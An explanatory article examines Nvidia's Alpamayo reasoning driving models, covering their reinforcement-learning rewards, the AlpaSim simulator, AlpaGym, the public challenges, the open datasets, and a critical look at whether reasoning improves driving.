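The loss weights all tokens equally, which helps to explain the last two problems. If a trace has 40 tokens and the path has 128, a model that writes "left" instead of "right" changes only one of the 168 terms in the sum, even though the mistake reverses the meaning of the sentence.

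Training also differs from driving. During supervised fine-tuning, the model predicts each word after the correct preceding words. On the road, it continues from its own words. If it begins a trace with "Keep speed because", the most likely continuation is a reason for keeping speed, even if a pedestrian is stepping into the road. Supervised fine-tuning gives it no practice dealing with such mistakes.

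### Three rewards for reinforcement learning

In the third stage, the model generates its own traces and paths for scenes from the Chain of Causation dataset. Software scores each attempt, and training makes attempts with high scores more likely. The score, or reward, has three parts.

**Reasoning quality.** Another AI model compares the trace with the one in the dataset and grades it from 0 to 5. The instructions define the grades roughly as follows:

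| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | The behaviour and its causes fully match the dataset. |
| 4 | The behaviour is correct and the causes mostly match. |
| 3 | The behaviour is roughly correct, but the reasoning is incomplete or slightly wrong. |
| 2 | The behaviour is partly wrong, or most of the reasoning does not match. |
| 1 | The behaviour is wrong. |
| 0 | The trace is unrelated to the correct one or its opposite. |

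The researchers name DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Nvidia's own Cosmos-Reason as examples of graders. They argue that such models are better at judging explanations of driving than at writing them. The grader also receives the trace from the dataset as the correct answer, which makes judging easier.

This makes the grade depend heavily on the dataset. If GPT-5 named the wrong cause, a better trace from Alpamayo could get a lower grade for disagreeing. The grader also receives the camera images from the keyframe, but still images cannot show how fast a pedestrian is walking. DeepSeek-R1 accepts only text, so it could compare the two traces but not check either against the images.

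The reward for **agreement between trace and path** is 1 if the two match on both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. To compare them, software converts the path into meta-actions, works out from the trace what the car is supposed to do, and applies fixed rules. For example, the reward is 0 if the trace is "Slow down to yield to the pedestrian" and the path continues at 10 m/s. It is also 0 if the software cannot find a decision in the trace.

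This reward checks only whether the path matches the behaviour stated in the trace, not whether the stated cause is real. A model that writes "Slow down for the red light" and brakes can get the full reward even if there is no traffic light. The reward is still important because the researchers found that traces and paths agreed less often than before when only the reasoning grade was rewarded.

**Path quality.** The last part compares the path with the human's and checks it for collisions and jerky motion:

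```
path reward = λ₁·(distance from the human's path)² + λ₂·(1 if there is a collision, otherwise 0) + λ₃·(jerk)
```

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. Going from steady speed to braking at 2 m/s² within a tenth of a second produces a jerk of 20 m/s³. Spreading the change over a full second reduces it to 2 m/s³, which is much more comfortable. The factors *λ* determine how much each term matters. They have to be negative because all three terms measure something undesirable.

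The distance term keeps the model close to human driving, but like an open-loop test, it can penalise a safe path that differs from the human's. This training is also open-loop, so the model's plans are never carried out and it can't learn from their consequences.

### How GRPO uses the scores

The researchers used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the method DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-R1. GRPO compares the grades of several attempts at the same scene, which is useful because some scenes are much easier than others. A grade of 3 may be poor on an empty road but excellent at a confusing junction.

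For each attempt *i* with reward *rᵢ*, the calculation in *Alpamayo-R1* is:

```
advantage   Aᵢ = rᵢ − average reward of the group
weight      wᵢ = exp(β·Aᵢ) / sum of exp(β·Aⱼ) over all attempts j
loss        −average of wᵢ · (log π(attempt i) − λ·KL)
```

The backbone learned to represent paths as tokens because the training method uses the logarithm of an attempt's probability. That probability is the product of the attempt's token probabilities, so the method can raise it directly. However, the action expert generates the path in the finished model, and it does not automatically improve when the backbone's path tokens do.

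Suppose that the model makes four attempts at the scene with the pedestrian and that only the reasoning grade counts. With *β* = 1, the weights are:

| Trace | Grade | Advantage | exp(advantage) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Slow down to yield to the pedestrian stepping into the road." | 5 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.70 |
| "Slow down for a pedestrian near the road." | 4 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.26 |
| "Slow down for the bend." | 2 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
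| "Keep speed because the road is clear." | 1 | −2 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The average grade is 3, which gives the advantages in the third column. The exponentials add up to about 10.6, and dividing each by this sum gives its weight. The best trace therefore has about 54 times as much influence on the update as the worst.

All the weights in Nvidia's formula are positive, so poor attempts become less likely indirectly. The probabilities must add up to 1, so raising those of the good attempts leaves less for the others. In DeepSeek's original version of GRPO, attempts with below-average rewards have negative advantages, which lower their probability directly.

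A higher *β* makes training favour the best attempt more strongly. With *β* = 0.5, the four weights would be 0.51, 0.31, 0.11 and 0.07. With *β* = 2, the best attempt would get 0.88, the second-best 0.12 and the other two almost nothing. A high value speeds up learning if the grades are reliable, but it increases the effect of a single wrong grade. If all four attempts have the same grade, each weight is 0.25 whatever the value of *β*, and the model learns very little from the scene.

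The KL term increases the loss as the model moves further from a reference model, usually the one from supervised fine-tuning. Without this term, the model might start using unnatural phrases that happen to get high grades, or lose some of the driving skills it learned earlier.

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation because the model has to produce several attempts for every scene and another large model has to grade them. The researchers therefore concentrated on scenes where the model's probabilities for its attempts conflicted with the rewards. To find these scenes, they used the same exponential formula to calculate from the rewards how likely each attempt should be, then compared the results with the model's own probabilities. In the example, the rewards imply probabilities of 0.70, 0.26, 0.03 and 0.01. The scene is valuable for training if the model gives the highest probability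 to "Keep speed because the road is clear". If its probabilities are already close to the implied ones, it has little left to learn from the scene. The researchers added a similar number of random scenes to keep the training data varied.

The experiments with these rewards used a model with only half a billion parameters. They are evidence that the method can work, but the size of the effect could be quite different in a model with 10 billion parameters.

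### The recipe in the 2026 models

Nvidia's first release, the Alpamayo 1 weights from January 2026, had been through supervised fine-tuning but not the third stage, reinforcement learning. The released model therefore differs significantly from the one in the paper, even though Nvidia treats Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1 as two names for the same model. In March, Nvidia's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) introduced Alpamayo 1.5, which was trained with reinforcement learning, as was Alpamayo 2 Super.

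| | Driving data | Traces | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alpamayo-R1* paper | 80,000 hours | 700,000 segments | Yes, in a small model |
| Alpamayo 1 | 80,000 hours | 3 million | No |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 80,000 hours | 3 million | Yes |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | About 115,000 hours | About 3.7 million | Yes |

The figure of 3 million traces for Alpamayo 1 comes from Nvidia's August fact page and is more than four times the number in the paper. Nvidia may have labelled more data before the release, or may be counting several traces for each video segment.

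Much less is known about how Nvidia trained the newer models, because it has described them in model cards and blog posts instead of research papers. The posts do not show whether Nvidia still uses the same three rewards. The model card for Alpamayo 1.5 lists improvements from reinforcement learning, but the numbers come from the half-billion-parameter model in the paper. The card still contains an editing note, ending in "Reminder not to publish," about updating the numbers once there are results for the 10-billion-parameter model.

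The same card lists 17 public datasets among the training data, including DriveLM, DriveGPT4 and Senna. *Alpamayo-R1* had listed these three among the datasets with weak links between causes and actions. Alpamayo 1.5 also answers questions about a scene, and the datasets may be useful for that even if their explanations of driving decisions are poor.

Developers can apply parts of the recipe themselves. Nvidia has published scripts for supervised fine-tuning and for reinforcement learning with rewards that developers choose. It has also released a labelling program that derives meta-actions from a recorded path, selects keyframes and has a vision-language model write the traces, without human annotation. Another tool, AlpaGym, moves GRPO into a simulator, where the model's actions affect what happens next.

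Alpamayo 2 Super can also write Chain of Causation labels, so developers no longer need a model such as GPT-5 for this. It normally explains the path the human drove. If a recording has no future path, it can predict one and explain that instead, but the label then describes what Alpamayo would do, which may not be what a good driver would do.

Nvidia compared these labels with expert annotations on 8,000 clips. An AI judge gave the labels a similarity score of 0.652, while Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model of about the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 0.450. Nvidia's post gives the same two scores for a different test, in which the two models answered questions about driving scenes. Two different tests are unlikely to produce identical scores, so at least one of the pairs is probably a copying error.

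## What do the AlpaSim simulator and the open datasets provide?

AlpaSim puts a driving model in control of a virtual car on reconstructed stretches of real road, so developers can run closed-loop tests without risking a real collision. The Physical AI Open Datasets contain recorded drives, reconstructed scenes for AlpaSim and written reasons for driving decisions. Developers can use the datasets for training and testing.

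### From a recorded drive to a 3D scene

A typical AlpaSim scene begins as a 20-second recording from a real car. Nvidia's reconstruction software, NuRec, converts the recording into a 3D scene by Gaussian splatting, which builds the scene from a very large number of soft-edged blobs, each with its own position, size, colour and opacity. The software renders the scene from the real cameras' positions, compares the resulting images with the recorded ones, and adjusts the blobs until the two sets look almost the same. Vehicles and pedestrians have their own blobs, which follow the recorded movements.

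To render a picture from a new position, the software projects the blobs onto the image and blends them from front to back:

```
pixel colour = c₁·α₁ + c₂·α₂·(1 − α₁) + c₃·α₃·(1 − α₁)·(1 − α₂) + …
```

Here *c₁* and *α₁* are the colour and opacity of the nearest blob at that pixel, *c₂* and *α₂* those of the next, and so on. If the nearest blob has an opacity of 0.6 and the next 0.5, they contribute 60% and 20% of the colour. Everything behind them contributes the remaining 20%.

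Each AlpaSim scene has a ground surface and a map in addition to the pictures, according to *OpenLongTail* (2026), a paper that uses AlpaSim to test driving models. AlpaSim uses the surface and map to measure progress and to detect collisions and off-road driving, since the pictures alone do not show whether the car has left the road.

### One step of the simulation

AlpaSim repeats the same five steps throughout a drive:

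1. The renderer produces the camera images for the car's current position.
2. The driving model receives the images and the car's recent motion, and returns a trajectory.
3. A controller works out the steering and acceleration that will keep the car closest to this trajectory.
4. A vehicle model calculates where those commands take the car. It is a bicycle model, which simplifies the car to one front and one rear wheel.
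5. The other road users move to their next positions, and AlpaSim checks for incidents.

The next images show the scene from the car's new position. A 20-second drive has 200 of these rounds, ten per second. The car follows only the first tenth of a second of each 6.4-second path before the model plans a new one.

In the example of the pedestrian who steps off the kerb, the human driver in the recording might have braked at 2 m/s² while the model brakes at only 1 m/s². After one second, the simulated car is half a metre further ahead than the human's car was, and 1 m/s faster. The pedestrian looks larger in the next image, and the model has to continue from the position and speed that resulted from braking too gently.

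In AlpaSim, the renderer, driving model, controller and traffic are separate programs, so developers can replace any of them. They can also add an artificial delay to see how a slow model would drive. AlpaSim runs several scenes at once to save time. Nvidia explains in its introduction to the simulator that the model can plan for one scene while the renderer works on another.

### How AlpaSim measures driving

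For *Alpamayo-R1*, Nvidia's researchers chose 75 difficult 20-second scenarios and used four measures:

- The **off-road rate** is the percentage of scenarios in which the car leaves the drivable area.
- The **close-encounter rate** is the percentage in which the car gets too close to another road user. The paper does not define how close that is.
- The **AlpaSim score** is the average distance in kilometres between events. An event is either an off-road excursion or a close encounter.
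- The **at-fault AlpaSim score** leaves out close encounters for which the car was not responsible, meaning those in which another vehicle came up from behind.

Suppose a model drives a total of 12 km over the 75 scenarios, leaves the road in nine of them and has a close encounter in three others, two of them from behind. Its off-road rate is 12% and its close-encounter rate is 4%. Its AlpaSim score is 12 km ÷ 12 events = 1 km. The at-fault score leaves out the two encounters from behind, so it is 12 km ÷ 10 events = 1.2 km.

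The published results do not fit this definition of the at-fault score. The model without reasoning has an at-fault score of 0.86 km, more than twice its overall score of 0.38 km, but close encounters make up only about a fifth of its events. Leaving out some of those encounters could not raise the score that much, so the researchers probably calculated the at-fault score in some other way.

The researchers chose scenarios with dense traffic and many interactions, so these short distances do not mean that the car would leave an ordinary road every few hundred metres. The scores are useful for comparing models on the same scenarios, but not for predicting how often a car would fail on the road.

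Nvidia reports some evidence that AlpaSim results carry over to real driving. Its researchers combined simulated drives with real ones and reduced the variance of some road-test measurements by up to 83%. At the full 83%, they would need about a sixth as many real drives for the same precision. This shows that the simulated results are statistically useful, but not that every simulated drive is realistic.

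### Driving away from the recorded path

The cameras recorded the scene from one path only. If they passed a parked van on its left, no picture shows its right side, so the software can't check its reconstruction of that side. *AETHER* (2026), a paper that presents a competing simulator, traces the shortcomings of reconstruction-based simulators to this problem. The recording limits what these simulators can reconstruct, but a closed-loop test keeps taking the car to places the recording did not cover.

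A model may therefore make a mistake because the picture is wrong. To reduce this problem, *Alpamayo-R1* excludes events in which the car was more than four metres from the recorded path. This rule also excludes real driving errors. If a model misses a sharp bend and drives straight on, it may be five metres from the recorded path when it leaves the road, and the event would not count. The true off-road rate could therefore be higher than the published one.

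Nvidia also offers Harmonizer, an AI model that cleans up rendered images. It can correct odd colours and badly reconstructed moving objects, but Nvidia acknowledges that the model cannot recover parts of a scene that the software never reconstructed.

A more radical solution is to have an AI model generate the images. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) replaced NuRec with a generative model and kept the rest of AlpaSim the same, with Alpamayo 1.5 as the driver. A generative model can fill in the far side of the van, but only with a plausible guess. If it leaves out a cyclist who was really there, the test becomes easier than the real situation.

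Even close to the recorded path, AlpaSim's images may be unfamiliar to a model trained only on real ones. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four published driving models that had never trained in AlpaSim, and each scored zero in at least half of 433 scenes. They attribute this partly to the change of setting, so poor scores in AlpaSim do not necessarily mean poor driving on the road.

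### Traffic that does not react

In the *Alpamayo-R1* tests, the other vehicles and pedestrians repeat their recorded movements whatever the simulated car does. If the model brakes for a pedestrian one second earlier than the human driver did, the recorded car behind keeps going and may hit the simulated car, although a real driver would probably have braked.

The at-fault score is supposed to leave out such collisions from behind, but replayed traffic distorts other situations too. At an all-way stop, the other cars set off when they did in the recording, even if the simulated car is already in the junction. Because they don't react to the simulated car, a model can't learn from them whether it drove too aggressively.

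Gao and colleagues found that better driving does not always raise a model's score. When they had their model stop exactly where the human stopped and wait exactly as long, its score did not measurably improve. The scoring software did not check traffic lights, and a replayed car could hit the back of a car that stopped correctly but set off slightly late.

In mid-2026, Nvidia released a learned traffic model that lets other road users react to the simulated car. It builds on CAT-K, a training method from *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (2024). Such a model works much like a language model, but its tokens are short movements instead of words. At each step, it estimates how likely each possible movement is for every road user, given the map and surrounding traffic. If the simulated car brakes early, the car behind becomes more likely to brake too.

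Traffic models can also drift from realistic behaviour as small errors build up. CAT-K, short for "closest among top-K", lets the model make some of these errors during training. At each step, it takes the *K* movements with the highest predicted probability and chooses the one that brings the road user closest to its next recorded position.

Suppose that *K* is 3 and a recorded driver brakes hard. The model gives these probabilities:

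| Movement | Probability | Among the top three? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 50% | Yes |
| Slow down slightly | 30% | Yes |
| Speed up | 10% | Yes |
| Brake hard | 5% | No |

Of the three likely movements, CAT-K chooses "slow down slightly" because it is closest to what the driver did. This leaves the simulated road user slightly too far forward, and the model learns which movement would bring the road user back towards the recording. The model therefore trains on its own mistakes while staying close enough to the recording to learn from it.

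Reactive traffic makes the simulation more realistic, but its realism is hard to verify in the most important case, when the tested car drives badly. Recordings of careful human drivers contain few examples of how others respond to a car that cuts them off or stops for no reason. If the simulated drivers avoid such a car better than real drivers would, the test will miss the car's mistakes.

### AlpaGym

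Small errors can build up over a drive, and open-loop training does little to prevent this. Suppose a model drifts 10 centimetres to the right every second. In open-loop training, each prediction starts from where the human was, near the middle of the lane, so the drift after one second is always 10 centimetres. In closed-loop driving, each error adds to the last. A car 1.9 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.5 metres wide, has 80 centimetres on each side, so it reaches the edge of the lane after eight seconds.

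AlpaGym, which Nvidia announced with the reactive traffic model, trains a driving model inside AlpaSim to expose it to such drift. The model drives through a scene, software scores the whole drive, and the training program updates the model before it drives through more scenes. By default, the updates use GRPO, which raises the probability of the better attempts at the same scene.

In its guide to AlpaGym, Nvidia suggests a simple reward to start with:

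```
reward = progress − 10·(collision) − 5·(off-road) − 0.01·(distance from the human's path)
```

If progress is 1 for a complete drive, a drive that finishes without an incident at an average distance of half a metre from the human's path scores 0.995. A drive that leaves the road halfway scores about −4.5. A safe path that differs from the recording therefore barely lowers the score.

A weakness of the reward is that its "collision_any" measure appears to include collisions that are not the model's fault. With replayed traffic, the model might learn to avoid stopping because other cars run into it from behind. The reactive traffic model should make this less likely.

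Gao and colleagues provide independent evidence that training in AlpaSim reduces accumulated steering errors, although they used their own method instead of AlpaGym. They first trained openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, on recordings of human drivers, after which it left the road or its route in 56 of 433 scenes. After they also trained it on situations it had reached by its own driving in AlpaSim, this fell to 16. At-fault front collisions stayed at 15, probably because the training corrected only the steering and did not teach the model to brake.

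Training in a simulator takes a lot of computing power. According to Nvidia's *AlpaGym* page, Alpamayo 1.5 was the only model the software supported in August 2026, and it needs at least two graphics processors. Around the same time as AlpaSim, Nvidia had introduced RoaD, a method that requires fewer simulated drives than reinforcement learning. It guides the drives towards the human driver's path and then trains the model to imitate them.

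### The closed-loop driving challenge

In June 2026, Nvidia opened two public competitions, one for driving and one for explaining driving decisions. Nvidia runs the driving competition, the *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), with the University of Hong Kong and KE:SAI, a group that publishes open driving models.

It has two tracks. The PAI-AV track uses Nvidia's recordings from nine countries in Europe, Asia and North America. The nuPlan track uses an older dataset from the self-driving company Motional and is easier to enter. *Argus* (2026), a paper on a driving model for both tracks, gives the scene lengths.

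| | PAI-AV | nuPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a scene | About 20 seconds | About 5.5 seconds |
| Time between plans | 0.1 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Training data and existing models | Private ones allowed if the team discloses them | Public ones only |
| Deadline | 31 October | 16 November |

Teams submit their software, and the organisers run it on scenes the teams have never had access to. Each team may make three official submissions per month across both tracks, which makes it hard to improve a score by trial and error. In each track, the first-placed team and the most innovative one win a small Nvidia AI computer worth about $4,700.

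Gao and colleagues describe the scoring in the PAI-AV track. A drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road, or strays at least four metres sideways from the route corridor. Otherwise, its score depends on its progress *p* relative to the human driver:

```
score = min(p / 0.8, 1)
```

A car that travels 60% as far as the human driver scores 0.75, and one that travels at least 80% as far scores 1. The challenge counts leaving the route as a failure, whereas the *Alpamayo-R1* tests ignored events far from the recorded path. Traffic is still replayed, so the challenge does not test how well a model negotiates with other drivers.

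The leaderboard ranks teams by a "capability score" instead of their average score. The capability score estimates a model's ability from its results on scenes of different difficulty, using a statistical method from educational testing.

The organisers corrected the evaluation more than once. In an early version, following the human driver's exact path could count as a violation in some scenes. On 22 October, they fixed a fault that had wrongly recorded cars as leaving the route, and rescored all existing entries.

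*Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (Shu, Hong and Guo, 2026) describes the winning entry in the nuPlan track. The entry is a public driving model that does not write reasons, with a few hand-written rules added, such as keeping a stationary car still until the vehicle ahead has moved away. The average distance between at-fault incidents rose from 0.83 to 1.77 km. The entry's capability score was 2573, compared with 2444 for the unmodified model, but the uncertainty ranges were about 300 points wide, so small differences in the ranking mean little.

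### The reasoning challenge

Nvidia runs the *Physical AI AV Reasoning Challenge* (2026) with Texas A&M University. In the main track, a model receives camera video of a rare or difficult situation and explains in writing what the car should do and why. No part of the challenge involves driving. The test has 260 such situations from 199 clips, and the organizers keep the correct explanations secret.

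A model may submit up to six explanations per event. An AI judge called AlpaJudge compares each with the reference explanation and scores it from 0 to 1, but only the first explanation counts for the ranking. Missing answers score zero, so teams gain nothing by leaving out hard cases. As with the reasoning reward in Alpamayo's training, a model may lose points for a valid reason that isn't in the reference.

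In a second track, with no prize, models write labels for 290 clips from Nvidia's public data. The deadline for both tracks was 31 October.

On 6 October, Nvidia removed 24 events from the main test because it had published human descriptions of the same clips in another dataset. Teams could have used the descriptions to find out what the driver did and why.

### Contents of the open datasets

The largest dataset contains 310,895 clips of 20 seconds each, or 1,727 hours of driving. That is about 2% of the 80,000 hours used to train Alpamayo 1. According to Nvidia, the recordings come from 25 countries and more than 2,500 cities. All clips include video from several cameras and distance measurements from lidar, which uses laser pulses. Just over half also include radar data.

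TrustThink's *Physical AI Autonomous Vehicles*, an outside summary of the dataset, also lists calibration files and machine-generated annotations. The calibration files give each camera's position and lens properties, which developers need to reconstruct a scene or combine several views.

In 2025, Nvidia described the planned dataset as covering the US and 24 European countries, so those may be the 25 countries. If so, the Japanese and South Korean scenes in the driving challenge would test models in countries that the open data does not cover.

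A separate dataset contains the reconstructed scenes for AlpaSim, each built from six camera views. It had about 900 scenes in January 2026 and later grew to more than 1,500. The larger set still covers only about eight hours of driving, so it includes few rare situations. Developers can add scenes by reconstructing their own recordings with NuRec.

### Comparison with other public datasets

Nvidia's collection is much larger than the datasets researchers have traditionally used to train object-recognition models. Motional's nuScenes has 1,000 20-second scenes, and the perception part of the Waymo Open Dataset has about 2,000. Some other collections are closer in hours of driving but have fewer sensors. Motional's nuPlan includes camera and lidar data for only about a tenth of its drives. BDD100K, from the University of California, Berkeley, uses a single camera, and OpenDV-2K consists mostly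 of driving videos from YouTube.

| Dataset | Approximate hours | Sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's main driving dataset | 1,727 | Several cameras and lidar, radar for about half |
| nuScenes | 6 | Six cameras, lidar and radar |
| Waymo Open Dataset (perception) | 11 | Five cameras and lidar |
| nuPlan | 1,200 | Cameras and lidar for about 120 hours |
| BDD100K | 1,100 | One camera |
| OpenDV-2K | 2,000 | One camera |

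Nvidia accurately describes its dataset as "one of the largest". It is not the largest in hours, but few others combine so many hours with several cameras, lidar and wide geographical coverage.

Even so, the dataset is small for studying the long tail. If one clip in 100,000 shows a busy junction where the traffic lights have lost power, the dataset has about three such clips. That may be enough to test whether a model makes an obvious mistake, but not to train it on the many ways such a junction can look.

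### Reasoning labels and later additions

The main dataset originally had no written reasons. In March 2026, Nvidia announced hand-checked reasoning labels for part of it and released them soon afterwards. Nvidia also announced a benchmark of unusual situations, such as rare kinds of road user, bad weather, sensor noise and illegal driving.

Later in the year, Nvidia's *CASCADE* added much more detailed annotations for 2,066 clips, or about 11.5 hours. Human annotators recorded when each relevant road user acted and what caused the action. A reasoning trace might be "Slow down to yield to the pedestrian", while CASCADE can also record when the pedestrian began to cross, where the pedestrian was relative to the car, and which other vehicles reacted. Developers can, for example, search for all clips in which a car slowed down because of a pedestrian.

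To find suitable clips, Nvidia's researchers picked more than 2,000 eventful examples by hand and trained a classifier on them. The classifier selected about 30,000 candidates from the full dataset, and the annotators labelled some of these. Because of this selection, unusual events are far more common in CASCADE than in ordinary driving, so developers cannot use it to estimate how often such events occur.

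Other companies are publishing similar material. Motional (2026) released nuReasoning in September and called it the first open dataset to focus on reasoning in long-tail driving. Nvidia had already released reasoning labels for its own recordings, so the claim holds only if those labels count as an addition to a general driving dataset and not as a dataset focused on reasoning.

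## Does reasoning make the model drive better?

Nvidia's own tests suggest that reasoning improves driving, but mainly when the model predicts paths from recordings. When small versions of Alpamayo-R1 learned to write a reason before each path, their paths came closer to those of human drivers, especially in difficult situations. The evidence from closed-loop tests, where the model's output controls the car, is much weaker. In November 2026, a model with no language component beat Alpamayo 1 in Nvidia's own simulator, despite being less than a hundredth of its size.

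### How minADE measures a path

Nvidia's open-loop results use a measure called minADE, short for minimum average displacement error. The average displacement error (ADE) of a predicted path is the average distance between its points and the places where the human driver was at the same moments. The model predicts several paths, usually six, and minADE is the error of the best one:

```
ADE of path k  = average over all time steps i of ‖ predicted position i − human's position i ‖
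minADE₆        = the smallest of ADE₁, ADE₂, …, ADE₆
```

Suppose the human driver steered around a double-parked van. In five of the model's six paths, the car waits behind the van, and each path has an ADE of 8 metres. In the sixth, the car steers around the van, and the ADE is 0.8 metres. The minADE is therefore 0.8 metres. This is reasonable in one respect, since waiting was also a good decision and the model should not lose points for including it.

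However, the tester finds the best of the six paths by comparing them with the human's path, which a car on the road doesn't have. When Nvidia's researchers instead measured only the most likely path of a model with half a billion parameters, the error was 2.12 metres, more than twice the minADE of a comparable model.

A car could try to pick the best path itself. In the 2026 paper *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners*, Alpamayo 1.5 generated eight candidate paths at a time, and a separate trained component chose among them. Over 100 AlpaSim scenes, the average driving score rose by 0.03 with four cameras and by 0.05 with one. The car left the road less often but collided slightly more often.

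### Predicting paths with and without reasoning

*Alpamayo-R1* compares three fine-tuned versions of the same base model. One outputs only a path. Before giving a path, the second names the manoeuvre (a meta-action such as "yield") and the third writes a full reasoning trace. All three learned from the same recordings, so differences in their results should come from the added text. The table gives the minADE over six seconds in metres.

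| Test | Path only | Manoeuvre, then path | Trace, then path | Change from path only to trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, no route | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.955 | −1.6% |
| 3 billion parameters, no route | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.908 | −7.0% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, with route | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.794 | −4.8% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, with route, difficult situations | 0.994 | 0.928 | 0.868 | −12.7% |

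The version with traces has the lowest error in every row, which is more convincing than any single result. The largest improvement is in difficult situations, as Nvidia had hoped, and is the source of the "12%" in the paper's abstract.

Naming the manoeuvre accounts for about half of that improvement, and for almost three quarters in the larger model. Much of the benefit may therefore come from choosing a manoeuvre before working out the path, and less from identifying the causes. Without a route, the smallest model did slightly worse when it named the manoeuvre, so even this effect is not consistent.

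In the difficult situations, the reasoning traces reduced the error by 2.5 centimetres over the first three seconds and by 12.6 centimetres over six. The larger reduction over six seconds makes sense if the traces improve decisions, because whether a car yields or goes hardly affects its position at first but makes a difference of many metres a few seconds later.

The published averages don't show whether the 12.6-centimetre improvement makes the driving safer. If every path moved 12.6 centimetres closer to the human's, that would not make it safer. But the average would improve by the same amount if one path in 50 moved 6.3 metres closer and the rest stayed the same, and the car might then be stopping for pedestrians it would otherwise have hit.

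One of the paper's examples does show a better decision. At an all-way stop, Alpamayo-R1 writes that it must yield to a black SUV and a white pickup in the junction, and its path does so. The researchers say the models without reasoning traces failed to anticipate such interactions. But they chose the example, so it does not show how often Alpamayo-R1 makes better decisions.

### Compared with other improvements

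The same experiments allow a rough comparison with other ways to improve a small model. Making the path-only model six times as large did not reduce its error, which went from 0.971 to 0.976 metres. Adding data helped little beyond a certain point. In a separate test, the researchers increased the training data from 500,000 to 2 million video segments, and the error fell only from 0.880 to 0.874 metres. They kept the number of training steps fixed, so longer training might have made better use of the extra data.

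Giving the path-only model the route cut its error by 14%, about three times as much as the reasoning traces did in the same kind of test.

The open-loop results have other limitations. The comparison with and without reasoning covers models of 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, while Alpamayo 1 has 10 billion. Reasoning helped the 3-billion model more, which suggests that the benefit might grow with size, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The test recordings come from different areas than the training recordings, which is good practice, but they are internal to Nvidia, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

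The model with traces both trains on written reasons and writes one every time it plans a path, so the comparison also can't separate these two effects. The reasons might help mainly during training, in which case a car could skip writing them and save time. Testing this would require a model that trains on traces but produces only paths when it drives.

### Closed-loop results

The researchers then tested the path-only and reasoning models in the 75 difficult AlpaSim scenarios, without route information. The paper's results section does not give the models' size.

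| Measure | Path only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Off-road rate | 17 ± 3% | 11 ± 2% |
| Close-encounter rate | 4 ± 3% | 3 ± 2% |
| AlpaSim score | 0.38 ± 0.04 km | 0.50 ± 0.08 km |
| At-fault AlpaSim score | 0.86 ± 0.11 km | 0.87 ± 0.18 km |

The abstract presents the first two rows as a 35% reduction in the off-road rate and a 25% reduction in the close-encounter rate. The second claim has almost no support. The difference is one percentage point, or three quarters of a scenario out of 75, and the stated errors are two to three times as large.

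The off-road result is better. The rates correspond to about 13 off-road scenarios without reasoning and 8 with it. The difference is 6 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.6 (the square root of 3² + 2²) if the stated errors are standard errors. In that case, two equally good models would differ by at least 6 points about one time in ten. Comparing the models scenario by scenario could be more precise, since both drove the same ones, but the table contains only totals.

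The at-fault score hardly changed, although it should have risen noticeably when off-road events fell by a third. The published at-fault scores do not fit Nvidia's definition, so they are not strong evidence against the claim that reasoning improves driving, but they do not support it either.

The clearest improvement is in staying on the road, which is odd because Nvidia argues that reasoning helps with unusual situations and other road users. That benefit should show up in the close encounters. One possible explanation is that a model without a route has to choose a direction at each junction, and writing "turn left" commits it to one. Another is that the reasoning traces help it steer around roadworks and parked vehicles. The published totals cannot distinguish between these explanations.

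### The road test

Nvidia's researchers also tested Alpamayo-R1 in a car in city traffic. They report that it handled complex situations without human intervention. In the one drive they illustrate, the car slows for a red light, waits, and turns once the light is green.

The test shows that the model can control a real car in real time, which a simulator cannot prove. The paper gives neither the distance driven nor the number of drives, so readers cannot judge from the test how safe the car is. A system that needs an intervention every 33 km on average could still, by chance, drive 100 km without one.

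The road test also doesn't show whether reasoning improves driving, because the researchers didn't drive the path-only model on the same roads for comparison. The test therefore doesn't support their conclusion that the improvements in simulation carry over to real roads.

### Scores of the released models

Nvidia has since published scores for the full-sized models. The Alpamayo 1 scores come from its model card, *Alpamayo R1 10B*, and the others come from the technical introduction to Alpamayo 2 Super.

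| | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo 2 Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpaSim score | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 1.37 ± 0.10 | 1.50 ± 0.13 |
| Number of AlpaSim scenes | 910 | 913 | 913 |
| minADE over 6.4 seconds, difficult recordings | 1.22 m | 0.916 m | 0.911 m |
| Number of recordings | 937 | 1,434 | 1,434 |
| Reasoning benchmark | Not given | 0.414 | 0.433 |

The AlpaSim score almost doubled from Alpamayo 1 to 1.5, but the increase does not show what reasoning contributes, because all three models write reasoning traces. Alpamayo 1.5 also has a newer backbone, accepts navigation guidance and was trained with reinforcement learning. The open-loop scores come from different sets of recordings.

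Alpamayo 2 Super has about three times as many parameters as 1.5, but its path error is only 5 millimetres lower. Its lead in AlpaSim is smaller than the combined uncertainty of the two scores, though it may have driven there with only four of its seven cameras.

Its explanations did improve, by about 5% on the reasoning benchmark, but OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.5 scored higher, at 0.502. Explaining driving decisions is evidently a different skill from driving, and Nvidia's scores do not show that improving one improves the other.

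### Outside tests of Alpamayo

SIMFORGE-AI's *SIMFORGE-D1.5*, the model card for a compressed version of Alpamayo 1.5, reports that the original passed 75.5% of 94 AlpaSim scenes. It caused a collision in eight scenes and left the road in 15. The compressed version, with about a third fewer parameters, passed 74.5%.

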